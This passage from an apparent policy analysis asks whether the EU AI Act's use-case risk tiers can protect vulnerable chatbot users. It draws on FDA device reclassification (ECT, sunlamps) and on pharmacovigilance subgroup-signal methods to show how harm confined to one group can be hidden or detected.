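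Like a limit on total harms, the threshold of 45 million users makes sense for a service with 159 million users, but it doesn't protect the man with psychosis if Wren has only 200,000. The act does require online platforms open to minors to protect minors' safety, even if the platforms fall below that threshold, but a private chatbot that publishes nothing may not count as an online platform.

### Whether a longer list would close the gap

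The Act misses products like Wren mainly because Annex III doesn't list them. "Companion chatbots" describes a purpose about as clearly as "software that scores exams", and providers advertise that purpose. If legislators added it to Annex III, Wren's provider would have the high-risk duties, including the duty to consider minors and other vulnerable groups, and could use different safeguards for the 14-year-old and the man with psychosis. Wren would be classified as riskier than it is for healthy adults, but this would burden them little.

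Legislators can also act quickly when they agree on a problem. The ban on non-consensual intimate imagery took effect less than seven months after the Commission's review pointed out the gap.

General chatbots are harder to list in Annex III. ChatGPT is sold as a tool for almost anything, but some people use it as a companion. Under the draft guidelines, a listed use counts unless the provider of such a tool consistently excludes it. Adding companionship to the list could therefore make all of ChatGPT high-risk, even for people who only want help with a spreadsheet. If OpenAI consistently excluded companionship in its terms, advertising and examples, ChatGPT could stay in the lower tier even if lonely users kept confiding in it.

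An entry for companions would also not protect the person recovering from anorexia, who asked a general chatbot for a meal plan. Legislators could add diet advice to the list, but a tip about investing can be dangerous to someone in debt, and agreeing with what a user says about the neighbours can be dangerous if the user has psychosis. Use-case tiering is itself the problem for general chatbots, because covering all such cases would require listing a large share of the ordinary things people ask them, and the list would then no longer separate risky uses from safe ones.

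## What medical device reclassification shows

The United States has sorted medical devices into risk classes since 1976, so it has long dealt with cases where the right tier depends on the patient. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can reclassify a device type, which means moving it to another risk class. It can also use a split classification, which puts one device type in different classes for different uses or patient groups. If split classes work, legislators don't have to give every user of a product the same tier.

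### The three device classes

Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need little more than a registered manufacturer and good manufacturing practice. Makers of class II devices, such as blood pressure monitors, must also meet requirements written for that type of device, called special controls. They usually have to show that a new model is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which typically requires clinical studies. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies in which meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $24 million for a class II device and $75 million for a class III device.

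A device's class depends on which controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. According to the FDA's *Reclassification* page, the agency needs evidence that general and special controls are sufficient before it can move a device from class III to class II. Moving a device from class II to class III requires evidence that those controls are insufficient. A novel device starts in class III whatever its risks, and stays there until somebody shows that it belongs in a lower class. Class III therefore contains both devices known to be dangerous and devices that nobody knows enough about. The EU's AI Act has the opposite default, since a chatbot that matches nothing on the high-risk lists stays out of the high-risk tier.

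Reclassification requires new information, which can include a fresh analysis of old data. The FDA must publish a proposal with its evidence, convene a panel of outside experts and consider public comments. It completed 43 reclassifications from 2013 to 2025, 33 downwards and 10 upwards, with none in 2022 or 2023. Six of the 43 device types are now split between two classes, depending on each device's technology or purpose.

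### Electroconvulsive therapy

One of the six is the machine for electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which treats severe mental illness by passing a current through the patient's head to cause a seizure. ECT machines were already on sale when Congress passed the device law in 1976. The FDA put them in class III in 1979, but manufacturers of such older devices could keep selling them without premarket approval until the FDA formally demanded it, which took 39 years for ECT. Until then, manufacturers could bring out new models by showing that they were equivalent to old ones, which is normally the class II procedure.

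The FDA's *Neurological Devices; Reclassification of Electroconvulsive Therapy Devices* (2018) describes how the agency decided which uses of ECT devices to move from class III to class II. In January 2011 an expert panel agreed that the devices should stay in class III for schizophrenia, mania and related disorders. The panel could not agree about depression, and it split evenly on catatonia, a condition in which patients may stop moving and speaking. In December 2015 the FDA proposed class II for severe depressive episodes, but only in adults who had not responded to other treatment or who urgently needed help. After more than 3,400 comments, the final order of 26 December 2018 added catatonia to the class II uses and lowered the minimum age to 13.

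| Condition | Patients | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Catatonia or a severe depressive episode | Aged 13 or over, and either treatment-resistant or in urgent need | II |
| Catatonia or a severe depressive episode | Aged 13 or over, but neither treatment-resistant nor in urgent need | III |
| Catatonia or a severe depressive episode | Under 13 | III |
| Schizophrenia, bipolar mania and related disorders | Any age | III |

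A tier system can therefore take account of who the patient is. Age, diagnosis, treatment history and urgency all help determine the class, even though the machine may be the same in each case.

However, the FDA drew these lines because some uses had better evidence than others, not because it had measured which patients ECT harms most. In one University of Iowa study, for example, most patients with either depression or mania improved markedly, but the study included 422 patients with depression and only 37 with mania. ECT for mania stayed in class III because the studies were few and small, some patients were also taking other drugs, and alternative treatments existed. The FDA found only a few isolated reports on children under 13 and did not re-evaluate that age group, so its order does not show that ECT is more dangerous at 12 than at 13.

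The evidence on teenagers was better, though still thin. The 2011 panel's briefing had not reviewed different age groups, but people who commented on the proposal sent in 29 articles about children and adolescents. One study tested 16 adolescents about a week after treatment and found that their attention, recall and verbal fluency had worsened. They had recovered by a second test, on average eight and a half months after treatment. Another study compared 16 young people with bipolar disorder who had ECT with 16 who refused it. Those who had ECT spent an average of 74 days in hospital, against 176 for the others, although patients who refuse a treatment may differ from those who accept it. The public consultation changed the class for a group that makes up about 1.5% of ECT patients.

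The FDA's default protects people about whom little is known, but it can keep a treatment in the strictest class because the group that might need it is too small to study. The European Commission took the opposite risk with self-help chatbots by treating incomplete evidence as a reason to wait before adding them to the high-risk list.

### Patients' accounts as evidence

Many of the comments came from patients and their relatives, some of whom said ECT had helped while others blamed it for lasting damage. The FDA did not accept these accounts, or doctors' accounts of their own practice, as valid scientific evidence, because they lacked enough detail about the treatment and its outcomes. The agency's rules allow such reports to serve as early warnings that a device may be dangerous, but not to determine the device's class.

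One commenter had analysed adverse-event reports on ECT. Such reports record harm to people using a product, whether or not the product caused it. In most of the ones analysed, patients described lasting problems with memory and thinking. The FDA replied that adverse-event reports rarely establish a cause and don't show how often a harm occurs. Its own search found 27 more reports from February 2011 to December 2017. About half concerned cognitive changes, mostly memory loss, and none concerned anyone under 18.

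The absence of reports about minors is weak evidence that ECT is safe for them. If 1.5% of ECT patients are adolescents and ECT harms them as often as adults, the expected number of adolescents in 27 reports is about 0.4. Even if adolescents were twice as likely to be harmed, the expected number would be less than one. Detecting harm confined to a small group requires many more reports and better methods of analysing them.

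Patients' accounts did affect the warnings. The patient leaflet must mention that some people have reported permanently losing memories of events in their lives, even though the FDA thought the clinical literature did not support this. That is a reasonable compromise. People with strong feelings are the most likely to write to a regulator, and the regulator can't tell from their letters how many other patients were fine. But when few researchers have studied a group, letters may be most of the evidence.

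### What a split class controls

The split restricts doctors less than the table suggests. US law forbids the FDA to interfere with the practice of medicine, so a doctor with a class II ECT machine may use it to treat schizophrenia or to treat a 12-year-old. The class determines what the manufacturer must do before it can market the machine for a particular use. The class depends on the use the manufacturer states, as the AI Act's tiers depend on the use the provider states.

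Critics told the FDA that manufacturers would have no reason to pay for premarket approval of the class III uses, since doctors could already use class II machines for them. The FDA disagreed and replied that manufacturers must apply before marketing a machine for those uses, but it did not explain why they would want to apply. If the critics are right, the uses with the least evidence will stay in class III indefinitely, while some patients receive the treatment anyway.

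### Sunlamps

Tanning beds and other sunlamps are also medical devices under US law. In June 2014 the FDA moved them from class I to class II for all users, in a Federal Register order titled *General and Plastic Surgery Devices*. An expert panel had discussed them in March 2010, and the FDA formally proposed the change in May 2013.

For sunlamps, unlike ECT, there was evidence of greater danger to people who started young. A review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer found that people who first used sunlamps before age 35 had a 75% higher risk of melanoma than people who never used them. A later analysis also found that risk rose more among those who started younger.

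One commenter in effect made the over-classification argument, saying that melanoma is mainly genetic and that stricter rules were unnecessary for people without a predisposition. The FDA accepted that personal risk factors matter, but cited several analyses linking sunlamps to melanoma. It also cited evidence that indoor tanning raises the risk of skin cancer in people with dark as well as light skin. That evidence counters the suggestion that some users face no extra risk, but it doesn't show that the extra risk is large enough to justify class II for each group, as a group-based test would require.

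The FDA used warnings to address the differences between users. Every sunlamp must carry a notice in a black box that people under 18 should not use it. The instructions and sales material must also warn people who have had skin cancer or have a family history of it. But a warning doesn't stop a tanning salon from admitting a 15-year-old. The FDA could not ban minors from using sunlamps in the reclassification order, because restrictions on sale or use require a separate regulation.

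In December 2015, the FDA proposed requiring tanning salons to turn away anyone under 18 and to obtain a signed acknowledgement of the risks from adults. The proposal, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2015), argued that young skin may be especially vulnerable to ultraviolet radiation and that minors often discount information about risk. It cited research showing that college-age students tan despite knowing the long-term dangers, and that high school students who tan are also more likely to binge-drink or use illegal drugs. If minors do discount such information, the black-box warning is least effective for the people it is mainly meant to protect. The age check would not have covered people who used their own tanning beds at home, because the proposal did not count them as operators.

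The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) withdrew the proposal on 16 March 2026, after more than 8,100 comments. The FDA cited scientific and technical concerns, possible unintended consequences and alternatives suggested by commenters, and said it might still propose new rules. Sunlamps remain in class II and the warning still applies. Whether a teenager can use a tanning bed depends on state law, which ranges from bans to parental consent and minimal safeguards, according to Dermatology Times' *Addressing Concerns as FDA Pulls Proposed Tanning Bed Ban for Minors* (2026).

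Moving all sunlamps to a higher class took about 13 months from proposal to final order, but the attempt to bar minors from using them failed after more than ten years. This may be partly because the restriction raised harder political questions, as commenters cited personal choice, parents' right to decide and the burden on small businesses. Still, it is odd that sunlamps have one class for all ages despite evidence that their danger depends on age, when ECT's class varies by age without such evidence.

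### Banning a device for one use

The law can also prevent a regulator from distinguishing between uses. The FDA may ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. In 2020 it banned devices that give electric shocks to the skin to stop people from injuring themselves or attacking others, but not similar devices for other purposes, such as quitting smoking. The skin-shock devices are unrelated to ECT. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a Massachusetts residential school that used the banned devices on some residents with disabilities, challenged the ban in court.

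In July 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the school, two to one. The majority held that the FDA could ban a device altogether but not for one use only, because banning one use of an otherwise legal device would interfere with doctors' freedom to choose treatments. Congress amended the law in December 2022 to let the FDA ban a device for particular uses.

Before the amendment, the FDA could put a device in different classes for different uses, but it could not ban a device for some uses and allow it for others. The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act have a similar limit, since they cannot prohibit a chatbot only for teenagers. The amendment shows that legislators can fix this kind of gap, but it distinguishes between uses, which would not help if the same use were safe for one person and dangerous for another.

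### The record across many devices

Other devices had long waits like ECT's. When Congress passed the device law in 1976, more than 170 types of high-risk device were already on sale, and the FDA let manufacturers keep selling them while it decided on their final classes. In 2009, 26 types still had no final class, and the FDA started the 515 Program Initiative to classify them. Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues (2023) found in *Medical device risk (re)classification* that this took another ten years. Ten of the types stayed in the high-risk class, ten moved to a lower class and six were split between classes.

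The researchers found no decision based on new clinical studies, although doctors had been using many of the devices for decades. They also found that the FDA's decisions did not always match the safety record. Manufacturers had recalled devices of 18 of the 26 types before the decision, and 12 of those 18 types moved to a lower class or were split. One type, a balloon pump that supports the heart, had 18 recalls of the most serious kind before its reclassification and 69 afterwards. Wider use or closer monitoring could explain the increase, so it doesn't prove that the new class made the pumps more dangerous. But it is a good reason to keep checking a device's safety after it moves to a lower class.

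Mooghali and colleagues suggest that the expert panels' advice may have made the FDA more willing to play down recalls. By their count, the panels agreed with the final class in 25 of the 26 cases. That count seems to overstate agreement on ECT, since the panel reached no consensus on depression or catatonia, the two conditions for which the FDA moved ECT devices to class II.

Rogers tried to measure how moving devices to a lower risk class affects safety by comparing devices that the FDA reclassified with similar ones that it did not, before and after the change. Rogers found no statistically significant rise in serious adverse events overall after moves from class III to class II. These events fell clearly after moves from class II to class I, with 61% to 71% fewer reports of hospitalisation than the comparison devices would predict.

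Only about a dozen device types moved out of class III on the FDA's own initiative, so the estimates for these moves are imprecise. In the preferred comparison, reports of hospitalisation rose by about three a year per device type, from an average of 0.25, which was statistically significant. Two other comparison groups gave increases of almost the same size that were not significant. The evidence therefore points more to a possible but poorly measured rise than to no rise. Wider use could explain some of the increase, because manufacturers submitted about four times as many new devices after the rules relaxed. Rogers could not adjust for this because only three of the device types had usable data on how often doctors used them.

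Rogers attributes the fall after devices moved to class I mainly to lawsuits. Complying with class II rules had given manufacturers a legal defence, and once they lost it they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most among large firms, which cannot easily avoid paying damages by going bankrupt. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another set of devices in 2015, after this defence had disappeared, safety did not change. Lighter regulation may therefore be safe only where injured people can sue successfully. That is hard if they must prove that months of conversation with a chatbot made an illness worse.

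The age of the technology also mattered. In Rogers's estimates, moves from class III to class II tended to make the mix of reported events more serious for device types less than about 30 years old, and less serious for older ones. It makes sense to be more careful with products whose ways of failing are not yet fully known, though it would be a mistake to apply the 30-year figure to software.

Neither study can show whether reclassification hurt a particular group of patients. Mooghali and colleagues sort devices by medical field and by whether they are implanted or keep patients alive. Rogers sorts the safety results by manufacturer size and the age of the device type. A falling total could hide a rise within a small group. If a group accounted for 10 of every 100 serious events before the change, its events could double to 20 while everyone else's dropped from 90 to 20, and the total would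 still fall by 60%.

### Who decides who gets the product

The comparison with chatbots has a serious weakness, because patients cannot use an ECT machine on their own. A licensed practitioner decides who receives the treatment, and the FDA relies on this at almost every difficult point in its order. When commenters complained that "treatment-resistant" was vague, the FDA replied that clinicians understood the term. When others warned of higher risks for elderly patients, pregnant women and people with several illnesses, it made the practitioner responsible for managing those risks. The instructions recommend testing a patient's memory before and during the course of treatment, so that someone can act if it declines. The four rows of the ECT table are usable because a professional can examine a patient and choose the right row.

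Nobody does that for the person recovering from anorexia who asks a chatbot for a 1,200-calorie menu. A doctor at least decides whether to use a device outside its stated purpose, but chatbot users decide for themselves what to use a chatbot for. Classification by stated purpose would therefore protect chatbot users even less than it protects ECT patients.

Sunlamps are a closer match for chatbots, since people use them without a prescription and often for pleasure. Staff at a salon could check a customer's age, but a chatbot on a teenager's phone is more like a tanning bed at home, where there are no staff. There is also evidence that young people tan despite knowing the risks, which is a reason not to rely too much on notices and labels for chatbots.

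In one respect, though, chatbots are easier to control than either device. A tanning bed's manufacturer never meets its users, but a chatbot's provider can process every message and change the replies. If a user mentions an eating disorder, the provider's software can respond to that immediately. It can't respond to what the user leaves out, and some age checks are easy to evade. Providers also earn money from the people they would have to turn away. Several commenters pointed out that doctors who give ECT do too, but doctors need a licence, and every US state requires a judicial proceeding before anyone can receive ECT involuntarily.

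Chatbots also change faster than ECT. Nearly eight years passed between the ECT panel and the final order, which was tolerable partly because studies of the treatment from the 1980s and 1990s were still useful. A single update can greatly change a chatbot's replies to people in distress, as OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT suggest, so a class based on how one version performs could be out of date before the comment period closes. Evidence about who is vulnerable lasts longer, because someone in a first episode of psychosis will still be vulnerable after the next update. A slow procedure could therefore usefully identify groups that need protection, even if it could not keep up with the product.

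Legislators could also copy the FDA's default and put every new type of chatbot in the top tier until its provider showed that lighter rules were enough. This would protect groups that nobody has studied yet, but it would also keep some chatbots off the market that are dangerous to a few users and harmless or helpful to most. Rogers found that patent filings and device submissions rose by roughly 140% to 315% after devices left class III, the strictest class, which suggests that its rules had been keeping many products off the market.

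## How adverse-event reports reveal harm confined to one group

The FDA's review of ECT found 27 recent adverse-event reports, far too few to show whether teenagers were in more danger than adults. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of adverse-event reports for drugs, held 15.4 million when Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues searched it for groups of patients at special risk (*Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, 2020). A similar search could find chatbot harms that depend on who the user is, if someone collected reports that included facts about the user.

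### Comparing shares of reports

In spontaneous reporting, doctors, pharmacists and patients tell a regulator about a harm they suspect a product caused. The reports don't show how often the harm occurs, because they leave out people who used the product without being harmed. A raw count of reports doesn't help much either, because a widely used product gets many reports of every kind.

Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing the mix of reports on different products. Suppose a regulator collects reports on many kinds of consumer software and wants to know whether one companion chatbot attracts an unusual number of reports about self-harm. It sorts every report into one of four cells:

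| | Self-harm | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is self-harm's share of the chatbot's reports divided by its share of the reports on everything else:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

If self-harm makes up 10% of the chatbot's reports and 2% of reports for other products, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. Analysts commonly look for at least three reports, a PRR above 2 and a chi-squared statistic above 4. These thresholds appear in *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of bempedoic acid plus ezetimibe fixed-dose combination*. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts are from those expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. A result that meets all three thresholds is a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

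The PRR can be calculated without a count of users because both percentages are shares of reports, but this also means it can't give a rate of harm per user. Twenty reports of self-harm might come from 20,000 users or from 2 million, so the reported risk could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 with the same PRR. Because a tier's threshold is a level of risk, even a very high PRR can't show that a product has crossed it.

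The PRR also depends on reports unrelated to self-harm. Suppose the chatbot has 200 reports, 20 of them about self-harm and 100 about a billing error. If the company fixes the error and those 100 reports stop, self-harm's share rises from 10% to 20% and the PRR doubles, although no more users are hurting themselves. And if most of the comparison products are chatbots with the same fault, self-harm will be common in their reports too, and the PRR will be close to 1.

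### How pooling can hide a signal

Now suppose the regulator knows whether each report concerns a minor or an adult. The figures are invented.

| Reports about | Self-harm reports on the chatbot | Self-harm reports on other products | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 20 of 200 (10%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 5.0 |
| Adults | 60 of 3,800 (1.6%) | 1,800 of 90,000 (2%) | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 80 of 4,000 (2%) | 2,000 of 100,000 (2%) | 1.0 |

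The chatbot's adverse-event reports contain a strong subgroup signal for self-harm among minors, but no signal across all users. A subgroup signal is a statistical sign that reports of a harm are unusually frequent within one group. If the chatbot's reports followed the pattern of other products, 4 of the minors' reports and 76 of the adults' would be about self-harm. The actual numbers are 20 and 60. Minors have 16 more reports than expected and adults have 16 fewer, so the overall total matches the expected 80.

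Adults may complain more about other things, such as subscription fees, which would lower self-harm's share of their reports. The adult figure therefore doesn't show that the chatbot protects adults from self-harm.

### Subgrouping and stratified adjustment

Statisticians have two ways of using the information about age. Subgrouping calculates a separate ratio for each group, as in the table. Stratified adjustment also divides the reports by age, but then combines the groups into a single figure. One version adds up the observed reports in all groups and divides by the sum of the expected ones:

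adjusted ratio = (20 + 60) ÷ (4 + 76) = 1.0

The adjusted ratio does not reveal the problem any more than the pooled one did. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this limitation is inherent in the method, because a weighted average across groups cannot show how the risk varies between them.

Adjusting for age solves a different problem, the false alarm that can arise when a product's users are mostly young. Suppose that self-harm makes up 10% of reports about minors and 2% of reports about adults for every product, and that most of a homework app's users are children. If the app has 200 reports about minors and 100 about adults, about 22 of the 300 will concern self-harm, or 7.3%. For the other products, whose reports are split between minors and adults as in the table, the share is 2.8%. The app's pooled PRR is therefore 2.6, which is high only because its users are young. Adjustment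 compares the 22 self-harm reports with the 22 expected for users of those ages and gives a ratio of 1.0.

A regulator who only adjusts for age can therefore believe that it has taken age into account and still overlook a danger to children.

### Evidence that subgrouping finds more

*Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* (Chandler, 2018) describes a real case like the invented one, a possible link in VigiBase reports between a common antibiotic combination and a rare inflammation around the brain. The database as a whole showed no excess of such reports, but there were 18 among men, where about 7 were expected, and 6 among women, where about 9 were expected.

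Chandler then looked for evidence for and against the pattern. Reports on amoxicillin alone also showed a larger excess in men, men's immune systems tend to be more prone to the suspected kind of reaction, and the liver damage the combination is known to cause is more common in men. Several patients had fallen ill again when they retook the drug, which is good evidence that the drug was the cause. Such evidence would be harder to get for a chatbot, since a user's second crisis could have many other causes.

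Sandberg and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of the methods on five databases, which checked the results against well-established drug reactions. Subgrouping performed better than stratified adjustment in all five. In the large international databases, it also beat the pooled analysis on both sensitivity (the share of real reactions it detected) and precision (the share of its signals that were real). In the smaller databases, better precision tended to come with some loss of sensitivity. Dividing the reports by age or by region was most useful.

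*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios in the US* (2023) also found that dividing reports by age raised the number of signals by 34.5%, from 58 to 78, and dividing them by sex raised it by 15.5%. Both methods had higher sensitivity and precision than the ordinary proportional reporting ratio.

Sandberg and colleagues divided VigiBase reports by age, sex, body mass index, pregnancy, underlying illness, country and region. They looked for harms that stood out in one group but not in the whole database, and whose ratio in that group was at least twice the ratio elsewhere. The invented chatbot would meet the second condition, since its ratio of 5.0 in one group is more than six times its ratio of 0.8 elsewhere.

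Reviewers examined 354 of the resulting signals, studied 19 in depth and told national drug safety centres about seven. The seven included a risk of low blood sugar in underweight people taking selegiline, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and hepatitis in people aged 75 or over taking the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The researchers write that this yield, 2% of the signals examined, was similar to that of earlier searches of VigiBase.

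The reviewers also rejected some signals, such as those for leuprorelin. The drug treats prostate cancer in men and endometriosis in women, so men and women may report different problems because they have different diseases. Reports about a chatbot could mislead in the same way. If adults mostly use it for spreadsheets and teenagers mostly use it for companionship, an excess of self-harm reports about teenagers might reflect how they use it rather than their age, and risk tiers based on use case could handle that. To find out whether age itself matters, the regulator would have to compare teenagers and adults who use the chatbot for the same thing.

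None of the seven confirmed signals concerned pregnancy or an underlying illness. This is discouraging because people recovering from anorexia or in a first episode of psychosis differ from other chatbot users in their health. Sandberg and colleagues attribute the result partly to poor data. They had to infer illnesses from the drugs listed in each report, and some of the categories were too broad to represent a shared risk.

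### Small numbers and false alarms

Splitting the reports into groups leaves fewer in each. If the chatbot had only ten reports about minors and one concerned self-harm, the PRR would again be 5, but one report is very little evidence. Sandberg and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a half to both the observed and the expected number before dividing. This lowers the ratio from 5 to about 4.6 when 20 reports are observed and 4 expected, but to about 2.1 when 1 is observed and 0.2 expected. Their method also raises a signal only when a wide margin of uncertainty lies entirely above 1, so a single report would not be enough.

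Dividing reports into smaller groups creates more comparisons, and therefore more false alarms. In *Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk*, Mahaux, Powell and colleagues (2023) counted more than 5 million combinations of drug, harm and age group in the FDA's database of adverse events. A test that wrongly flags one harmless combination in a thousand would raise about 5,000 false alarms in a set that size.

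Mahaux and colleagues used that database to test the Sandberg method independently. They compared its results with 27 cases from 2015 to 2019 in which the EU's drug safety committee had discussed a possible danger to a particular group. The method detected two of them. It detected 14 when the researchers dropped the condition that the harm must not stand out in the database as a whole, but this raised the total number of signals from 193,656 to 1,312,922, more than any regulator has the staff to investigate.

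The improvement from two to 14 suggests that harm to one group is usually at least partly visible in the pooled data. Exact cancellation, as in the invented chatbot example, is probably unusual. A regulator could often start with the harms that stand out overall and then check who suffers them, which takes less work than testing every group for every harm. This approach would still miss the antibiotic signal in men.

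The answer key included dangers that the committee had discussed but not confirmed. The committee had also used trials and other studies, so reports alone might never have revealed some of the dangers in it. These weaknesses don't affect Mahaux and colleagues' finding that only 58% of the reports gave the patient's age, although 89% gave the patient's sex. The looser method detected five of the six cases that involved sex and only one of the ten that involved an underlying illness.

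Missing data can distort a signal as well as weaken it. Suppose people who report a child's self-harm often leave out the age to protect the child. If 15 of the 20 self-harm reports about minors had no age, the regulator would see only 5 self-harm reports among 185 about minors, and the PRR would drop from 5 to about 1.4.

*A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* shows a trade-off between detecting more drug reactions and raising more false alarms. Dividing reports into clusters raised the number of known reactions found from 3,739 to 5,046, but it raised the number of signals that matched no known reaction even more, from 3,114 to 5,290. Some of those signals may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet, but the regulator has to check them all.

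Signals can also mislead when nobody checks them. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes an apparent link between statins, which lower cholesterol, and the fatal nerve disease ALS. An FDA investigation and later population studies found no increased risk. Fusaroli et al. warn that careless users of these methods may see meaningful connections between unrelated things (apophenia). The risk with chatbots is greater after a widely publicised death, because people who read about it will be more likely to report similar cases and less likely to report anything else.

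### Antidepressants and age

Antidepressants are perhaps the clearest example of an average that hid opposite effects. In the early 2000s, trials raised concern that the drugs might make some children and adolescents suicidal. An FDA analysis in 2004 found that young patients on the drugs had about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those on placebo. The agency added a boxed warning to the labels early in 2005. Its advisers also asked for a similar study of adults.

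*Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) pooled 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. The main analysis covered the 77,207 participants with psychiatric conditions, because suicidal thoughts were very rare among people who took the drugs for non-psychiatric reasons.

| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drug | On placebo | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 people |
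|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 64 of 4,780 | 21 of 2,621 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 5.3 more |
| 25 to 64 | 238 of 41,331 | 152 of 22,126 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 1.5 fewer |
| 65 or over | 12 of 3,907 | 24 of 2,397 | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 6.3 fewer |
| All ages | 314 of 50,043 | 197 of 27,164 | 0.83 (0.69–1.00) | 1.3 fewer |

An odds ratio below 1 means the problem was less common on the drug than on placebo. The drugs appeared slightly protective for all ages together, but strongly protective for older people and harmful for people under 25. The odds ratio for the youngest group is uncertain because its interval includes 1, but for suicidal behaviour alone it was 2.30 (interval 1.04 to 5.09).

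Stone and colleagues write that the overall result probably reflects the ages of the trial participants. In their data, the drugs were associated with 5.3 more cases per 1,000 people under 25 and about 2 fewer per 1,000 people aged 25 or over. The two effects would cancel out if about 27% of participants were under 25, but only 8% were in these trials.

The cutoff at age 25 is a convenience. A warning needs a cutoff, but no biological change happens on that birthday. When the researchers treated age as a continuous scale, the odds ratio fell by about 2.6% with each year. *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts* reports that in December 2006 an advisory committee recommended extending the boxed warning to young adults, and in May 2007 the FDA asked manufacturers to revise their labels.

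The evidence came from randomised trials, not spontaneous reports. The trials recorded adverse events, but they also counted everyone who took the drug and had a placebo group for comparison. Both were essential because depression itself can make people suicidal, so a report that a depressed patient became suicidal while on medication is almost no evidence about the medication's effect. The same is true of a report that a lonely teenager harmed himself after talking to a chatbot.

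This kind of evidence takes a lot of work to gather. The FDA had to ask eight companies for their records, since most of the trials were unpublished and the published ones seldom reported on suicidality. The companies searched their databases for fragments of words such as "overdos-" and "gas", but "gas" also matched "epigastric pain". Reviewers who did not know which treatment a patient had received then classified the cases. There were only eight suicides among nearly 100,000 people, too few to tell whether the drugs affect the suicide rate. Trials of chatbot users so far have had hundreds of participants, so they could easily miss an effect as large as the drugs' effect in people under 25.

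### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Doctors can check its reading against a blood sample from an artery. In 2020, researchers compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes and counted how often a patient's oxygen was below 88% when the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%.

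| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

In both sets of records, the oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Combining the Michigan readings from both groups gives an error rate of 5.3%, which is far below the rate for Black patients and somewhat above the rate for White patients.

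Under the definition used for chatbots, this counts mainly as a device that works worse for some people, like the biometric systems that misidentify ethnic minorities. It still shows how a reporting system can miss a serious difference between groups. A doctor who sees 94% on the screen has no reason to think anything is wrong, and so nothing to report. If the patient gets worse, the doctor will usually blame the illness.

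Adverse-event reports contained very little about inaccurate oximeter readings in patients with darker skin. In one set of 635 oximeter reports, 296 of them about deaths, the FDA found 99 with a possible link to an inaccurate reading. Three mentioned that the patient was African American, and three mentioned skin pigmentation. Most of the 99 didn't contain enough information to explain the inaccuracy.

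Routine hospital records revealed the difference because they happened to contain a second, more accurate measurement of the same thing. Most chatbot conversations have no comparable measurement. The provider has a record of what the chatbot wrote but rarely learns what happened to the user afterwards. Linking chat records to medical records could fill that gap, but it would reduce users' privacy.

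Manufacturers could also have looked for the problem before sale. According to Sleep Review, the FDA in 2013 recommended testing oximeters on diverse skin tones, yet only 25% of the FDA summaries published since 2016 for newly cleared oximeters contain any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. The figure was 4.1% before the recommendation. When a summary contains none of these terms, buyers can't tell from it whether the manufacturer did the test.

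Race was also an imperfect way to group patients. Hospitals record it, but the likely cause of the error is skin pigment, which varies a lot among people of the same race. The EquiOx trial therefore measured skin pigment directly in 631 intensive care patients (Healio, 2025). Device makers may soon need similar data, because the FDA and the international standards body ISO are updating their rules for oximeters, according to *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025). Age may be a similarly imprecise measure of how vulnerable a chatbot user is.

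### What AI incident databases contain

AI has no equivalent of VigiBase. For its first review of the AI Act's lists, the European Commission relied mainly on the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to find incidents in public sources, mostly news stories. It listed 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025.

The Commission found that the monitor's summaries were sometimes too brief for it to evaluate an incident precisely or put it in the right legal category. It therefore used terms such as "substantial part" and gave few exact proportions. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look. Of these, about two thirds concerned the prohibited practices and the rest concerned the areas in Annex III. The Commission lacked the information to classify some of this 30%.

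The exercise was useful for harms that are recognisable from a headline. It helped to identify the gap in the law on sexual deepfakes, which legislators then closed. But the Commission sorted the incidents by the part of the Act that might cover them. Its report does not break them down by the age, health or circumstances of the people harmed, and the summaries probably lacked the detail needed to do so.

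Better summaries wouldn't make the monitor suitable for calculating a PRR, because journalists choose stories that interest readers. A 14-year-old's death after months of conversation with a chatbot is more likely to make the news than a 50-year-old's relapse into alcoholism. A high share of minors among the incidents could therefore reflect greater danger to minors, greater reader interest in their stories, or both. Drug reports have biases too, but they include thousands of routine complaints about headaches and rashes that analysts can use for comparison.

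### Who must report harm from AI

Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to a person's health, to the market surveillance authority. Providers will normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone died. The article doesn't require reports to give the age, health or other characteristics of the person harmed, although an official form could include fields for them.

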